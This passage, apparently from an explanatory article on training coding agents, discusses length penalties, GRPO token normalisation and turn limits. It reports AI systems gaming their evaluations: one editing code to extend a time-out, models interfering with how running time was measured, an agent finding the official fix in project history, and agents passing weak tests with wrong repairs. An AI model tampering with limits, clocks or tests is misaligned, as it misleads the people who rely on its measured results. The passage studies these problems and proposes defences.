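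Applying the length penalty only to successful rollouts would remove the incentive to quit. At the same 0.002 points per turn, a success after 100 turns would receive 0.8 and every failure would receive 0, so even with a 1 per cent chance of success, trying would have a higher expected reward than quitting. The half-point for automatic submission in SWE-Master also avoids rewarding quitting, since it reduces the reward for some successes and treats all failures alike.

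Training can also favour certain answer lengths without an explicit length penalty. In its original form, GRPO divides the influence of each rollout by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 8,000 tokens then gets one eighth as much downward pressure on each token as a wrong answer of 1,000. Each token of a correct answer gets more encouragement when the answer is short, so training favours brevity in correct answers and length in wrong ones. Song and colleagues replaced the division with a fixed constant to prevent this. Unfinished answers are the longest, so the division weakens the pressure on their tokens the most. Scoring them as zero may therefore discourage them less than the standardised score suggests.

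### Limits during testing

A limit can change which behaviour scores best in training and which model looks better in a test. When Song and colleagues raised their agent's limit from 25 turns to 150, its success rate rose substantially and began to level off only beyond 125. A test with a limit of 25 turns would favour an agent that works quickly, even if a slower one would solve more problems given more turns. Whether that ranking is wrong depends on whether the limit is part of the task.

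An agent that can write and run code may also be able to change the limit. In 2024, Sakana AI reported an early case with its AI Scientist, a system that used language models to plan and run machine learning experiments. When an experiment took too long, the system tried to edit its code to extend the time-out instead of making the experiment faster. In 2025, METR reported that some leading models had interfered with how a test measured running time, so that their programs appeared faster than they were.

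These are clear cases of specification gaming, but whereas a masked model gains from a limit that stays in place, these systems tampered with the limit or the clock. These cases are also examples of task gaming, and neither masking nor penalties would prevent them. A limit is much harder to tamper with if a separate program enforces it and the agent has no permission to change that program.

In 2026, Liu and colleagues examined 60 attempts by an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B at problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection of software faults. In the default set-up, the project's stored history contained the official repair and the agent had access to the internet. The agent cheated in 19 of the 60 attempts, mostly by finding the repair in the history. When the researchers removed the history and blocked the internet, they found no cheating, and the success rate fell from 65 to 50 per cent.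 With only 60 attempts per set-up, the size of that drop is uncertain. None of the cheating involved a time limit, so the result doesn't show how often agents tamper with clocks.

Training tasks can be just as easy to game. Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 programming tasks from public collections and found that in 5,351 of them, nearly a third, a plausible but wrong repair could pass all the tests. They strengthened the tests for most of these tasks and trained two agents on the same 4,889 tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger tests. By step 250, the agent with the original tests had apparently mastered 40.9 per cent of its tasks, compared with 29.0 per cent for the other. Liu and colleagues treat the gap as an estimate of how much of that mastery was false. The agent with the stronger tests also did better on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 59.1 per cent at step 200,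 while the other agent's best score through step 350 was 55.5 per cent.
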